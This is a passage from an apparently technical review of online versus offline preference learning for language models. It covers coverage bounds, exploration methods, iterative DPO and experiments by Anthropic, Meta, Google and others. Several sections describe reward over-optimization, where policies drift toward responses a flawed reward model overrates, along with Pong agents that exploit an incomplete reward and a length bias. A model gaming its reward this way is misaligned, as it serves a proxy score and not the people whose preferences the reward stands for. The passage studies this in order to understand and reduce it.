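adds up this information, with a small constant $\lambda$ for stability. The uncertainty in a direction $v$ is $\lVert v\rVert_{\Sigma^{-1}} = \sqrt{v^\top\Sigma^{-1}v}$. If a dataset has 10,000 pairs but only 100 of them differ in some feature, by one unit each and in nothing else, the uncertainty about that feature is about 0.1. The other 9,900 pairs don't reduce it.

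For the pessimistic policy $\hat\pi$ and any policy $\pi$ one might compare it with,

$$J(\pi) - J(\hat\pi) \le 2b\,\big\lVert \mathbb{E}[\phi(x,\pi)] - \mathbb{E}[\phi(x,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})]\big\rVert_{\Sigma^{-1}},$$

where $\phi(x,\pi)$ stands for the average features of $\pi$'s responses and $b$ grows with the square root of $d$. The data therefore have to cover only the direction from the reference model to a good policy. Setting $\pi = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ makes the right-hand side zero, so the trained policy should be at least as good as the reference model however poor the coverage is.

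Xiong and colleagues then add new labels in batches. In each round, a main policy maximises the current reward estimate minus the KL penalty and generates one response in each pair. If the initial dataset is diverse, the reference model can generate the other. As the main policy approaches the best one, these pairs add information about the difference in reward between the best policy's responses and the reference model's.

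If the initial dataset is not diverse, a separate exploring policy generates the other response, which removes the need for a dataset with good coverage. The exploring policy should differ from the main policy where the reward estimate is most uncertain, as long as the information gained justifies its KL divergence from the main policy. With this batch-wise exploration, the main policy comes within about $\varepsilon$ of the best policy after roughly $d\log d$ rounds and, up to logarithmic factors, $d^2/(\gamma^2\varepsilon^2)$ labels in total.

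In practice, nobody can compute this uncertainty exactly for a neural network. Developers use substitutes, such as drawing the second response from a different checkpoint, as Anthropic did, or at a different sampling temperature, as Meta did for LLaMA-2.

In an experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model, a larger reward model stood in for the human labeller, and every method used 77,000 of its labels. DPO on fixed pairs reached an average reward of 2.15, as scored by this larger model. A hybrid method, which used 25,000 fixed labels and collected the other 52,000 over three rounds, reached 2.67. Multi-step rejection sampling reached 2.59 with only the fixed labels, which were used to fit a separate reward model. Most of the gain over DPO was therefore possible without new labels. The hybrid method took its second responses from the starting model, so the comparison didn't test an exploring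 policy.

### Why sampling is not the same as exploring

The factor $\gamma$ in that label count is the smallest slope of the Bradley-Terry curve, $1/(2+e^B+e^{-B})$. The multiplier $1/\gamma^2$ is about 26 when $B = 1$, 22,600 when $B = 5$ and 485 million when $B = 10$. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, point out that all earlier bounds for online RLHF grow exponentially with the reward range in this way. An upper bound alone doesn't prove that a method needs that many labels, but they argue that the exponential growth is a real problem.

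They argue that a comparison with a much worse response carries little information. Suppose two good responses have rewards of 10 and 11, and a labeller compares each 100,000 times with a response whose reward is 0. The first loses about 4.5 times on average and the second about 1.7 times, so even that many labels barely distinguish them. If the labeller compares the two directly, the better one wins 73% of the time, and a few dozen labels are usually enough to identify it. Comparing the policy's responses with the reference model's therefore becomes less useful as the policy improves.

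Chen and colleagues tested this with iterative DPO, which alternates between collecting new pairs and training on them. After three rounds, the policy's win rate against the starting model was 91.2% when both responses in each pair came from the latest policy and 89.4% when one came from the starting model. The paper's average rewards for the third round rank the two methods in the opposite order, which contradicts its own discussion. Two entries in the table appear to be swapped, so the win rates are more reliable.

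Drawing both responses from the current policy makes close comparisons more likely, but the policy may still never produce a better response. Exploration bonuses address this by rewarding the policy for trying uncertain responses. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) describes one such method, XPO. In each round, XPO samples one response from the current policy and one from a second policy, adds the labelled pair to all earlier ones, and trains on the full set with the DPO loss plus an "optimism" term. The second policy can, for example, be an even mixture of all the policies so far.

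Chen and colleagues explain that the bonus favours high reward estimates for responses whose rewards are uncertain, so the policy tries those responses and the labeller can correct the estimates. In the loss, the extra term lowers the probability of responses that the second policy has already sampled, relative to the reference model. This frees probability for other responses, but it also tends to make responses longer. The number of comparisons required by XPO's guarantee still grows exponentially with the reward range.

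Their own method, SE-POPO, changes the bonus and the opponent. The bonus depends on the estimated chance of beating an opponent policy, which can't exceed 1 however large the reward gap. The opponent generates the second response. It stays fixed for a block of rounds and is then replaced by the policy from that block. Each block raises the reward by a constant amount, even against a weak opponent, so after a number of blocks proportional to the reward range $R_{\max}$, the opponent is good enough for comparisons to be informative.

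The resulting number of labels grows as $d R_{\max}^7/\varepsilon^2$, apart from logarithmic factors. This avoids exponential growth, but $R_{\max}^7$ is already 10 million when $R_{\max} = 10$, so the formula is not useful for deciding how many labels to buy. The proof also requires the KL penalty to become very weak as training gets longer.

In practice the gains were small. Chen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds, with a reward model as judge. On new prompts of the same kind, iterative DPO had a win rate of 72.4%, XPO 73.0% and SE-POPO 73.3%. The length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 were further apart, at 36.1%, 38.2% and 40.1% in the same order. The implementation left out the part of the bonus that requires extra sampling from the current policy, so these figures are for a simplified version of the method.

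### How coverage improves from round to round

Training can also improve coverage without any bonus. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) analyse plain on-policy DPO in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*. In each round, the current policy generates both responses to every prompt, a labeller judges $n$ pairs, and DPO trains on the new batch while keeping the original reference model.

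They assume policies of the form $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(\theta\cdot\phi(x,y))$ and measure error as the distance $r$ between a policy's parameters and the best policy's. They also define coverage through features instead of single responses, by comparing how much the features vary under the target and under the source. This coefficient is never larger than the largest probability ratio and may be much smaller. Let $\kappa(r)$ be its worst value among policies within distance $r$ of the target. One round then reduces the error roughly according to

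$$r_{k+1}^2 \approx \frac{c}{n}\,\kappa(r_k),$$

where $c$ collects constants and logarithmic factors. A smaller error means better coverage, so the next batch is more informative and reduces the error further.

The values in the table are calculated as if this formula were exact, with a starting error of 5 and $\kappa(r)=e^{2r}$, the crudest bound the theory allows. The batches are large enough to reduce the error to 2 in the first round. The last column gives the error with the same number of labels when every response comes from the starting policy.

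| Batches of labels | Error with on-policy batches | Error with a fixed source |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 0.015 | 1.15 |

The fixed source would need about 18,000 batches to reach 0.015. The difference would be much smaller if $\kappa$ grew more slowly, but the cause would be the same. With a fixed source, coverage stays as poor as it was at the start for every label, whereas on-policy training has to overcome that poor coverage only at the beginning.

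Kim, Yun and colleagues prove that reducing the error from $R$ to $\varepsilon$ using pairs from the starting policy takes at least on the order of $\kappa(R)/\varepsilon^2$ labels in the worst case, whichever offline method is used. On-policy DPO needs on the order of the larger of $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ and $\kappa(R)\ln(R/\varepsilon)$ labels, up to logarithmic factors. High precision still requires many labels, but the $1/\varepsilon^2$ term is no longer multiplied by $\kappa(R)$, which is large when coverage is poor.

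These results support the strong form of the sample-efficiency claim only under certain conditions. The first batch must contain about $\kappa(R)$ labels, or the theorem doesn't guarantee improvement. If another model wrote the offline responses, the lower bound uses that model's coverage instead, so a good external dataset may remove much of the gap. The comparison also assumes that true rewards stay moderate as $R$ grows. Without that assumption, the number of labels for on-policy DPO includes a further factor exponential in the reward range.

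Off-policy data can improve the on-policy method. When half of each batch comes from a fixed set of prompts and responses, chosen before training to cover all the features, two rounds are enough and the number of labels needed no longer depends on the starting policy's coverage. But choosing that set requires a separate calculation for every prompt, which would be impractical for a language model. For purely on-policy training, the theory suggests using large batches at the start, when coverage is poor, and at the end, when precision matters, with smaller batches in between.

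### Assumptions that language models break

Coverage coefficients for whole responses are far too large to predict real label counts. The largest log-ratio between two distributions is at least as large as the average, which is the KL divergence, so $\kappa$ is at least $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$. For Anthropic's 2022 policy, mentioned earlier, $\kappa$ is therefore above 70 billion. If the number of labels needed grew in proportion to $\kappa$, a few hundred thousand would be far too few, yet developers train useful policies with that many.

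Preference training can raise the probability of good responses that are missing from its data, probably because the model generalises from the responses it has seen. In a simulation by Song and colleagues, 100 responses shared 16 features, and the 10,000 labelled pairs included only 50 of the responses. Both DPO and online RL raised the probability of the best response, even though it was not among the 50. When each response was independent of the others, DPO moved probability to unseen responses whether or not they were good. Real models are closer to the shared-feature case, but nobody knows which features determine their coverage, and those features change during training. Tang and colleagues found that coverage alone did not explain the gap between their online and offline methods.

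The theorems also assume that training finds the best solution to each round's problem. In practice, training takes a limited number of gradient steps, and the network may be unable to represent the ideal policy exactly, so a round can end further from the target than the theory allows.

All these analyses assume that true preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model and that the labeller follows them. Xiong and colleagues cite work in which people agreed only about 70% of the time. Random disagreement fits the Bradley-Terry model, but a labeller's systematic errors don't average out. Kim, Yun and colleagues note that if the labeller's preferences differ from the true ones, on-policy DPO converges to the labeller's preferences. When the labeller is a fixed reward model, each further round therefore brings the policy closer to that model's preferences, including its mistakes.

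## Why a reward model needs labels on the current model's responses

A fixed reward model's mistakes can do more harm as training goes on. RLHF makes high-scoring responses more likely, whether they are good or merely overrated by the reward model. As the policy moves further from the early responses that labellers compared, overrated responses can make up more of its output.

In the four-response example, suppose the reward model scores A, B and C correctly but gives D a score of 3, when its true reward is 0. The mistake is easy to miss at first because the SFT model writes D only 1% of the time. The table shows how the best policy for this reward model changes as the KL penalty weakens.

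| Policy | KL divergence | Probability of D | Average score | True expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 0 | 0.010 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Best for β = 2 | 0.05 | 0.035 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Best for β = 1 | 0.29 | 0.105 | 0.93 | 0.62 |
| Best for β = 0.5 | 1.93 | 0.505 | 2.00 | 0.49 |
| Best for β = 0.25 | 4.40 | 0.970 | 2.96 | 0.05 |

The average score rises from each row to the next, but the true reward peaks at β = 1 and then falls far below its starting value, a pattern called over-optimization. The reward model never changes, but its mean squared error rises from 0.09 on the SFT model's responses to 4.5 on those of the β = 0.5 policy.

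Suppose the developer now buys 100 more labels. If the pairs come from the SFT model, only about two will compare D with another response, and about 46 will compare A with B, whose scores are already right. If the pairs come from the β = 0.5 policy, about 50 will compare D with another response. D will lose most of those comparisons, so refitting the reward model will lower D's score. With that score corrected, training again at β = 0.25 gives a true expected reward of 1.57 instead of 0.05.

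Fresh labels are much less useful for correcting scores that are too low. If the reward model scored D correctly but gave C a score of 0 instead of 2, the β = 0.25 policy would write C about once in 2,100 responses, compared with once in 100 for the SFT model. Labels on the policy's own responses would almost never reveal the mistake, so the developer would need some form of exploration.

### Why more early labels may not be enough

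With enough labels on the SFT model's responses, the reward model in this example would score D correctly, because each response has its own score. Real reward models generalise from one response to another, and *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that even unlimited early data may be insufficient for them. When a network can't represent human preferences exactly, training it on early responses gives the best fit to those responses, which may not be the best fit to later ones. The paper therefore interprets over-optimization as covariate shift (the inputs change) under misspecification (the model is too simple to score them all correctly).

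For example, suppose summaries improve up to 40 words and get worse after that, the SFT model writes summaries of 20 to 35 words, and the reward model can only fit a straight line relating length to score. The reward model will learn that longer is better. With a million more labels on short summaries, it would estimate the slope more precisely but still give 80-word summaries very high scores. A few dozen comparisons of summaries between 40 and 80 words long could reveal the mistake.

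Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, found a length bias in their reward model. They had labellers make small edits that improved summaries, then compared the originals with the edited versions. When the edit shortened the summary, people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. Between 8,000 and 64,000 human comparisons, each doubling of the data raised reward model accuracy on validation pairs by only about 1.1%.

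They also measured over-optimization with human labellers. They trained policies against an early reward model, using KL penalties of different strengths, and asked the labellers to compare the policies' summaries with human-written ones. Light training improved the summaries. With more training, labellers preferred the policies' summaries less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually its predictions became negatively correlated with their preferences.

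*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) turned this pattern into a formula, with a fixed "gold" reward model standing in for human labellers. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold reward gained is roughly

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model's size and the amount of data behind it. The curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$. All the gain has gone by the time $d$ is $e$ times as large, which means a KL divergence about 7.4 times that at the peak. More early labels can change the curve, but as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out, the 2022 experiments varied the number of labels without finding an explicit law for its effect. A separate reward model isn't necessary for the problem to occur. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024)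 fits the same formula to methods such as DPO, with GPT-4 win rates in place of the gold reward.

### Early tests of fresh labels

The first test came before RLHF was used on language models. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games. A labeller compared pairs of clips one to two seconds long, and a reward model learned from these labels while the agent was training. In one variant, all the labels came from the beginning of training.

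For this comparison, a program that knew the true reward supplied 700 labels for each robot task and 5,500 for each game (apparently 5,000 in the variant with only early labels). The paper gives the results as learning curves and describes the early-label variant's performance as poor. In Pong, for example, the reward model captured only part of the true reward, and some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so the rallies went on indefinitely.

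Better labellers can't explain the difference, because a program gave the labels, and the numbers of labels were nearly equal. But the case is extreme because the agents began by acting at random, so early clips showed very little good play, whereas an SFT model already writes reasonable responses.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar comparison with human labellers on a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. For each label, a labeller picked the best of four responses. In the online version, labellers judged the current policy's responses throughout training, and the researchers refitted the reward model 19 times. In the offline version, labellers judged only the original model's responses.

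| Task | Human labels in each version | Share of prompts on which labellers preferred the online model |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing a story cheerfully | 5,000 | 50% |
| Continuing a story with vivid description | 5,000 | 52% |
| Summarising Reddit posts | 60,000 | 64% |
| Summarising news articles | 60,000 | 65% |

(The paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit posts, which contradicts its own results table.)

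Fresh labels made no clear difference on the style tasks. Ziegler and colleagues suggest this may be because those tasks need very little data. Consistent with this, 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 labels gave similar results. A reward model that learns a simple preference from early responses may remain accurate as the policy changes.

The advantage on summarisation is less certain than it looks. On Reddit posts, labellers preferred an online model trained with 30,000 labels to one trained with 60,000 in 60% of comparisons. If differences between training runs can outweigh a doubling of the labels, they could also account for much of the 64%. The online model won on both datasets, but repeating the runs with human labellers to check this would have been expensive.

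The labels were also a problem. The online model copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles, yet labellers strongly preferred its summaries to human-written ones. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labellers were mainly checking for copying, because it was a quick way to judge accuracy. Continuous collection made quality control harder, so the researchers didn't catch this in time.

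They concluded that collecting labels in batches would be better, and Stiennon and colleagues did so, alternating between sending out large batches and retraining on all the labels so far. The batches included summaries from the current policy, the initial policy, people and several baselines. Their final models were much better than those of 2019, but they had also used larger models, trained the labellers more carefully and changed the algorithm. They didn't compare batches with continuous collection, a comparison that Asghari and colleagues made in 2026.

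### Weekly rounds at Anthropic and Meta

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, applied repeated collection to a chat assistant at Anthropic. For about five weeks, they put new RLHF policies in front of crowdworkers roughly once a week, added the resulting labels to the existing data, and trained new reward models and policies. Their helpfulness data came from three sources:

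- 44,000 "base" comparisons of responses from the starting model
- 52,000 comparisons from rejection sampling, which usually generated 16 responses from the starting model and kept the one with the highest reward-model score
- 22,000 "online" comparisons of responses from the RLHF policies

Crowdworkers clearly preferred the final online model to one trained without the third set, but the online model had also used about 20% more data and better training settings. Bai and colleagues therefore compared two 52-billion-parameter policies trained with identical settings. One policy's reward model was trained on the 44,000 base comparisons, and the other's was trained on the same total, with about 15,000 comparisons from each of the three sets. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy.

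This rules out the number of labels as the explanation, but others remain possible. The policies trained on different prompts, because each used the conversations in its own reward model's data, along with some model-generated prompts. Bai and colleagues also think their crowdworkers probably improved during the project. Only a third of the mixed dataset came from RLHF policies, and another third came from the starting model's highest-scoring responses. The result may therefore reflect the value of good responses as much as the value of responses from the current model.

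Even the final reward model, trained on all three sources, overestimated how much crowdworkers would prefer the later policies. Over-optimization was only part of the reason. The reward model had scored single replies to existing conversations, whereas crowdworkers held whole conversations with the policies. When the researchers used it to score those conversations, a significant part of the discrepancy disappeared. A gap between predicted and actual preferences can therefore come from changes in the prompts as well as in the responses.

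Bai and colleagues also tested for over-optimization without new labels. They split their earlier data in half, trained a reward model on each half, then used one to train a policy and the other to score it as a check. The two models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the scores from the model used for training were higher. The check can't detect mistakes both reward models share.

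Meta collected far more data for *Llama 2* (2023), with over a million human comparisons in 14 weekly batches. As the policy improved, annotators labelled responses from the newer models. But later batches were also larger, the annotators had more practice, and Meta deliberately included more conversations with several turns. Without a comparison that held these constant, we can't tell how much the fresh responses contributed to the improvement from batch to batch.

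Fresh labels became harder to give in the Llama 2 data. Annotators increasingly rated the two responses as almost equally good, and less often called one significantly better. The final reward model of Bai and colleagues was also less accurate on later responses, scoring 74% on base comparisons, 70% on those from rejection sampling and 67% on the online set. When two responses' rewards differ by 0.1, the better one wins only 52.5% of the time, and identifying it takes well over a thousand labels, compared with a few dozen for a gap of 1.

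### Reward models built for a different policy

Recent work still finds that reward models become unreliable as the policy changes. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) tests a method that keeps adapting the reward model to the current policy's responses during training. The true reward rose faster than with standard RLHF, and the resulting policy did better on a separate evaluation. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes how developers improved a commercial chat model over many versions. The reward model predicted that new versions would beat their predecessors in 53.6% to 57.6% of comparisons, but human evaluators preferred them in only 50.2% to 52.5%. One version failed outright, which the developers attribute to over-optimization. A sharp disagreement between two reward models, one trained on internal traffic and the other on user traffic, had been a warning sign.

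A reward model built for one policy can also be mismatched with another from the start. Bai and colleagues took nearly all their labelled responses from 52-billion-parameter models, yet their reward model could still improve policies more than fifty times smaller. Some of the smaller policies were unstable during training, and the researchers thought this was probably because their responses were so unlike the labelled ones.

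Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, tested this kind of mismatch with 17 reward models and one starting policy, the SFT version of the open 8-billion-parameter model Tulu 3. They trained this policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard RLHF algorithm. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine benchmark tasks, and a version trained with DPO on the same preference data averaged 60.3. PPO reached about the DPO level with every reasonably accurate, well-matched reward model, although these reward models' scores on the paper's own benchmark ranged from 49.8 to 68.5.

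Results dropped significantly when the reward model was a poor match for the policy, even when its benchmark score was high. The largest drop came with a reward model built from Llama 3.1 Instruct instead of a Tulu model, although both descend from the same base model. Results also fell when the reward model's training prompts differed from those used in PPO.

The benchmark predicted performance much better when the policy stayed fixed. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with performance in best-of-16 sampling, in which the policy writes 16 responses and the reward model selects one. This method can make a response at most 16 times as likely as it was under the policy, which limits the KL divergence to about 2.8. PPO has no such limit, so it has more opportunity to find responses that a mismatched reward model overrates.

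Malik and colleagues attribute the drop to an "on-policy and off-policy factor", but they varied the reward model's starting network and its prompts, and did not separately test the effect of the source of the labelled responses. Their results are therefore good evidence for building a reward model around the policy it will train, but only indirect evidence for labelling that policy's own responses. They recommend reusing the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model in one's own setup instead of downloading the finished model.

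## Experiments that hold the labels fixed and change the source of responses

Training a reward model on a fixed set of pairs and using it to score fresh responses often produces a better policy than training the policy on the pairs directly. This is true even though the reward model adds no new human judgments and its scores become less reliable as the policy changes.

In most reinforcement learning, fresh experience helps because an agent that acts in its environment receives true rewards. Tang and colleagues point out that RLHF lacks this advantage, since the reward model learns from the same pairs that an offline method would use. In May 2024 they published experiments that measure the benefit of fresh data in RLHF and test five possible explanations for it.

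### The same loss with two sources of responses

The experiments used four public datasets: OpenAI's summaries of Reddit posts, Anthropic's separate sets of helpfulness and harmlessness conversations, and side-by-side comparisons of chatbots from Chat Arena. For each dataset, a preference model with 11 billion parameters was trained on the original labels and then used to relabel every pair. This "golden" model replaced human labellers and also evaluated the final policies.

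The policies had 770 million parameters. They first went through supervised fine-tuning on both responses of every pair, so the fixed pairs were roughly on-policy when preference training began. Most of the shift that the experiments measure therefore develops gradually, as preference training moves the policies away from those pairs.

In the offline arm, the policy trained directly on the relabelled pairs. In the online arm, a second preference model, also with 770 million parameters, trained on those pairs and then labelled the policy's new responses. The online arm had worse labels because they came from a small model trained to imitate the golden judge, not from the judge itself.

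Both arms minimised the loss of IPO, the variant of DPO:

$$\Big(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2.$$

The DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between winner and loser widens, whereas the IPO loss is lowest when the gap equals a fixed target, $1/(2\beta)$. With $\beta = 0.1$ the target is 5, so the winner's probability should grow by a factor about 148 times the loser's. (The paper's main text prints the target as $\beta/2$, but its appendix gives $1/(2\beta)$.) Tang and colleagues chose IPO because it works with either source of responses, whereas PPO needs samples from the current policy.

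The online arm used a single configuration and ran for 4,000 steps of 32 pairs, or 128,000 pairs in all. The offline arm had more chances to do well, because the researchers tried three learning rates, three values of $\beta$ and up to 20,000 steps. The golden model then compared each policy with a fixed opponent on 2,048 prompts. The opponent was a strong policy trained online with the golden model as the judge.

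Tang and colleagues plotted the win rates of many checkpoints against their KL divergence from the SFT model. Policies improve for a while and then over-optimize, so a comparison of final checkpoints alone would depend on when each run stopped. At equal divergence, online policies generally had higher win rates than offline policies, and their best win rate was higher on all four datasets. The lead was larger on summarisation and helpfulness than on harmlessness and Chat Arena.

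The test prompts came from the training data, so these results are weak evidence about performance on new prompts. The online arm also required more computation, because it involved training an extra model and generating two responses for every pair.

### Five explanations for the gap

The online arm may do better because it sees a greater variety of responses, written by many versions of the policy. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run, with its label, and trained a new policy on the saved data. Replaying the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run, apart from small numerical differences between machines. When they shuffled the pairs, the new policy did little better than one trained on the original dataset, except on Chat Arena.

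Besides variety, this result rules out extra pairs and a better judge as explanations for the difference, because the shuffled and online runs used the same number of pairs and the same labels, including the mistakes. The runs differed in whether each pair came from a policy close to the one it was updating. An approximate match was enough, since light shuffling did no harm, but heavier shuffling clearly reduced performance. On Chat Arena, even full shuffling reduced performance only slightly.

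However, shuffling also moves some poor responses from early in the run to the end of training, where they might undo earlier progress. The researchers therefore had the final online policy write both responses to every prompt and the golden model label the pairs. These responses were much better than those in the original dataset, but offline training on them for 20,000 steps improved only slightly on the SFT model.

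The theory of IPO predicts a better result. If the source can produce every possible response, training should move the SFT model towards responses that beat the source's. In practice, a strong policy produces only a narrow range of responses, most of which the SFT model rarely writes. Learning which of two such responses is better probably does little to correct the responses the SFT model usually writes.

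Two more datasets mixed responses from different stages of the online run. The table compares offline training on all five.

| Who wrote the two responses | Result of offline training |
|---|---|
| The original sources, imitated by the SFT model | Baseline |
| Every stage of the online run, in shuffled order | Little better than the baseline, except on Chat Arena |
| The SFT model and the online policy after 800 steps | Better or worse than the baseline, depending on the dataset |
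| The online policy after 800 steps and after 4,000 steps | Worse than with one response from the SFT model |
| The online policy after 4,000 steps, for both | Slightly better than the SFT model, with a low win rate |

Taking one response from the SFT model worked better than taking both from later policies. Tang and colleagues conclude that making a dataset more on-policy improves offline learning. But no new dataset was clearly better than the original, which was already close to the SFT model, so their evidence supports the narrower claim that good responses far from the starting policy make poor offline data. A large difference in quality within each pair didn't compensate, since the pairs from steps 800 and 4,000 had one and still did badly.

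A third explanation is that offline policies do worse because they are less able to tell good responses from bad. A policy trained with IPO can be used as a classifier that picks whichever response has gained more probability relative to the reference model. Offline policies reached about 70% accuracy at best on the original pairs, while the separate preference models reached 70–90%. However, accuracy and win rate showed little correlation, which suggests that this weakness did not hold the offline policies back.

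The online policies generated the best responses but classified slightly less than half of the original pairs correctly. Tang and colleagues suggest that this is because an online policy's responses change as soon as it makes some progress on one batch, so it never trains on a fixed set. No policy in either arm could pick the better of two of its own responses significantly more often than chance.

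The offline policies also lowered the probability of the original winners more than the online policies did. This likelihood displacement suggests a fourth explanation, that offline policies perform worse because the loss contrasts winners with losers. The researchers tested this with a "best-of-2" loss, which ignores the loser and trains on the winner as an ordinary supervised example.

The online advantage remained, except again on Chat Arena, where offline training did about as well and sometimes slightly better. But training on shuffled online data now matched online training. Coverage therefore seems to explain the gap under the supervised loss, while under IPO the order of the data matters too. One possible reason is that raising the probability of a good response is useful at any stage of training, while lowering the probability of a response the policy has already stopped writing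 risks the squeezing effect.

The last explanation was that the policies were too small. Tang and colleagues repeated the comparison with policies of 3 billion and 11 billion parameters, keeping the same 770-million-parameter preference model as the online judge. For each size, they compared each method's near-best results (the 90th percentile of all runs). On two of three tasks, the largest policies lost much less from training on shuffled data than the smallest did. The deficit from training on the original pairs also shrank, but more slowly.

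Larger models may therefore be less affected by stale data, though three sizes are too few to show whether the gap would disappear at larger sizes. The larger runs also used smaller batches and fewer steps to save computation, so model size was not the only difference between runs. The trend was unclear on Chat Arena.

Together, these tests explain much of why training a preference model first can work. A less accurate label on a response the policy currently writes can be more useful than an accurate label on one it no longer produces.

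### When fresh sampling makes no difference

If this account is right, fresh sampling should matter less when the policy needs to change only a little. Tajwar and colleagues had already tested that prediction in April 2024. They kept the method of scoring responses fixed across several algorithms and varied how old the responses were when the policy trained on them.

In the language-model runs, the policy generated a batch of responses and then trained on it in groups of 64. With a batch of 64, every update used responses from the current policy. With a batch of 256, the fourth update used responses the policy had generated three updates earlier.

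The first experiment used a toy problem in which each prompt was a single token and each response had ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100. One version of the reward favoured responses that the starting policy rarely gave, and the other favoured responses that it already gave often. Fresher samples made learning faster in both versions, but stale samples slowed it much less when good responses were already common. The policy received the true reward rather than a reward model's estimate, so the faster learning can't have come from correcting reward errors.

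They then trained language models on three tasks in which the reward depended only on the length of the response:

- In Min Length, shorter responses were better, down to an ideal length of zero. The starting model rarely wrote very short responses.
- Skew Length had the same goal, but 95% of the responses in the preference data had been cut short at random. The data therefore covered good responses better but had little overlap with the starting model's own.
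- In Mode Length, the best response was the one closest to a length of 203, the average in the dataset and a length that the starting model already produced.

A reward model trained on the preference data scored the responses, as in ordinary RLHF. In Min Length and Skew Length, PPO learned faster and produced shorter responses when trained on fresher samples. In Mode Length, the age of the samples made almost no difference to PPO. The same was true of two simpler algorithms, REINFORCE and reward-weighted regression (RWR), which does supervised training on the policy's responses and gives more weight to those with high rewards. Some of the most on-policy runs in Mode Length were unstable, so fresh sampling was slightly harmful in that setting and had no benefit.

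Chat Arena may be a similar case. Tang and colleagues did not check whether its best responses were already common under the SFT model, but if they were, that would explain why offline training did almost as well as online training.

The next table compares complete methods. The toy column shows the reward for the version with rare good responses, where higher is better, and the other columns show the final response length, where shorter is better.

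| Method | Responses used for policy training | Toy reward | Min Length | Skew Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO or IPO | Fixed pairs | 0.82 | 1.0 | 11.8 |
| On-policy DPO or IPO | Current policy | 0.92 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| PPO | Current policy | 0.92 | 20.5 | 15.8 |
| RWR | Current policy | 0.88 | 65.5 | 15.8 |

The top two rows use the same loss but differ in where the responses come from. On-policy sampling helped in the toy problem and in Skew Length. In Min Length, both methods reached the same length, but the on-policy version took 0.4 hours and the offline version took 1.3. The Skew Length result is less certain than it looks, because the reported spread for offline DPO (14.0) is larger than its average.

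PPO and RWR sampled fresh responses during training, but in both tasks their final responses were still longer than those of offline DPO. The choice of loss can therefore matter more than the source of the responses. Tajwar and colleagues recommend combining the advantages of both by applying a DPO-style loss to the policy's own responses.

The experiments also tested reuse, in which the policy takes several training steps on the same responses. In Min Length, PPO did about as well with eight passes over a batch as with one, because it ignores responses that have become too unlikely or too likely since the policy wrote them. Supervised training on the best of several samples lacks this safeguard. A second pass helped, but many more did harm.

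For a more realistic test, the researchers used instructions from the AlpacaFarm benchmark and a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model. The starting model wrote two responses to each prompt, and a reward model trained on human preferences supplied the labels. Both REINFORCE and RWR earned less true reward when they trained on staler responses. The effect of staleness therefore also appeared outside the length tasks, although even the stale runs used the policy's own recent responses rather than a fixed dataset.

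The paper's largest experiment used a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and UltraFeedback, with responses from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. According to a 13-billion-parameter reward model, DPO improved the model far more than supervised training on the preferred responses alone. Neither method generated new responses, so the result supports lowering the probability of rejected responses, not on-policy sampling. The paper's direct evidence about sampling comes from models with at most 1.4 billion parameters.

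### Comparisons that also change the judge or the algorithm

The gap looks larger in experiments with fewer controls. In February 2024, Guo and colleagues compared offline DPO with a version in which an AI judge labels the current policy's responses throughout training. The policy was PaLM 2-XS, the smallest of Google's PaLM 2 models, and the judge was the much larger PaLM 2-L; the paper does not give their parameter counts. The researchers also tried two other losses, IPO and sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC). Human raters compared the resulting models and scored their responses from 1 to 5.

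| Task and loss | Online better | Tie | Offline better | Average score, online and offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, DPO | 63.7% | 28.6% | 7.7% | 3.95 and 3.46 |
| Reddit summaries, IPO | 64.8% | 31.5% | 3.7% | 3.84 and 2.93 |
| Reddit summaries, SLiC | 71.4% | 27.0% | 1.6% | 3.85 and 3.23 |
| Helpfulness, DPO | 58.6% | 21.2% | 20.2% | 4.08 and 3.44 |
| Harmlessness, DPO | 60.3% | 35.9% | 3.8% | 4.41 and 3.57 |

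The two arms differ in more than the source of the responses. The offline arm used human labels collected in advance, while the online arm could request as many labels as it needed from a powerful AI judge. On summaries, offline DPO began to overfit at around step 3,500, and online DPO overtook it only after about 4,000 steps, by which time it had used roughly 512,000 AI labels.

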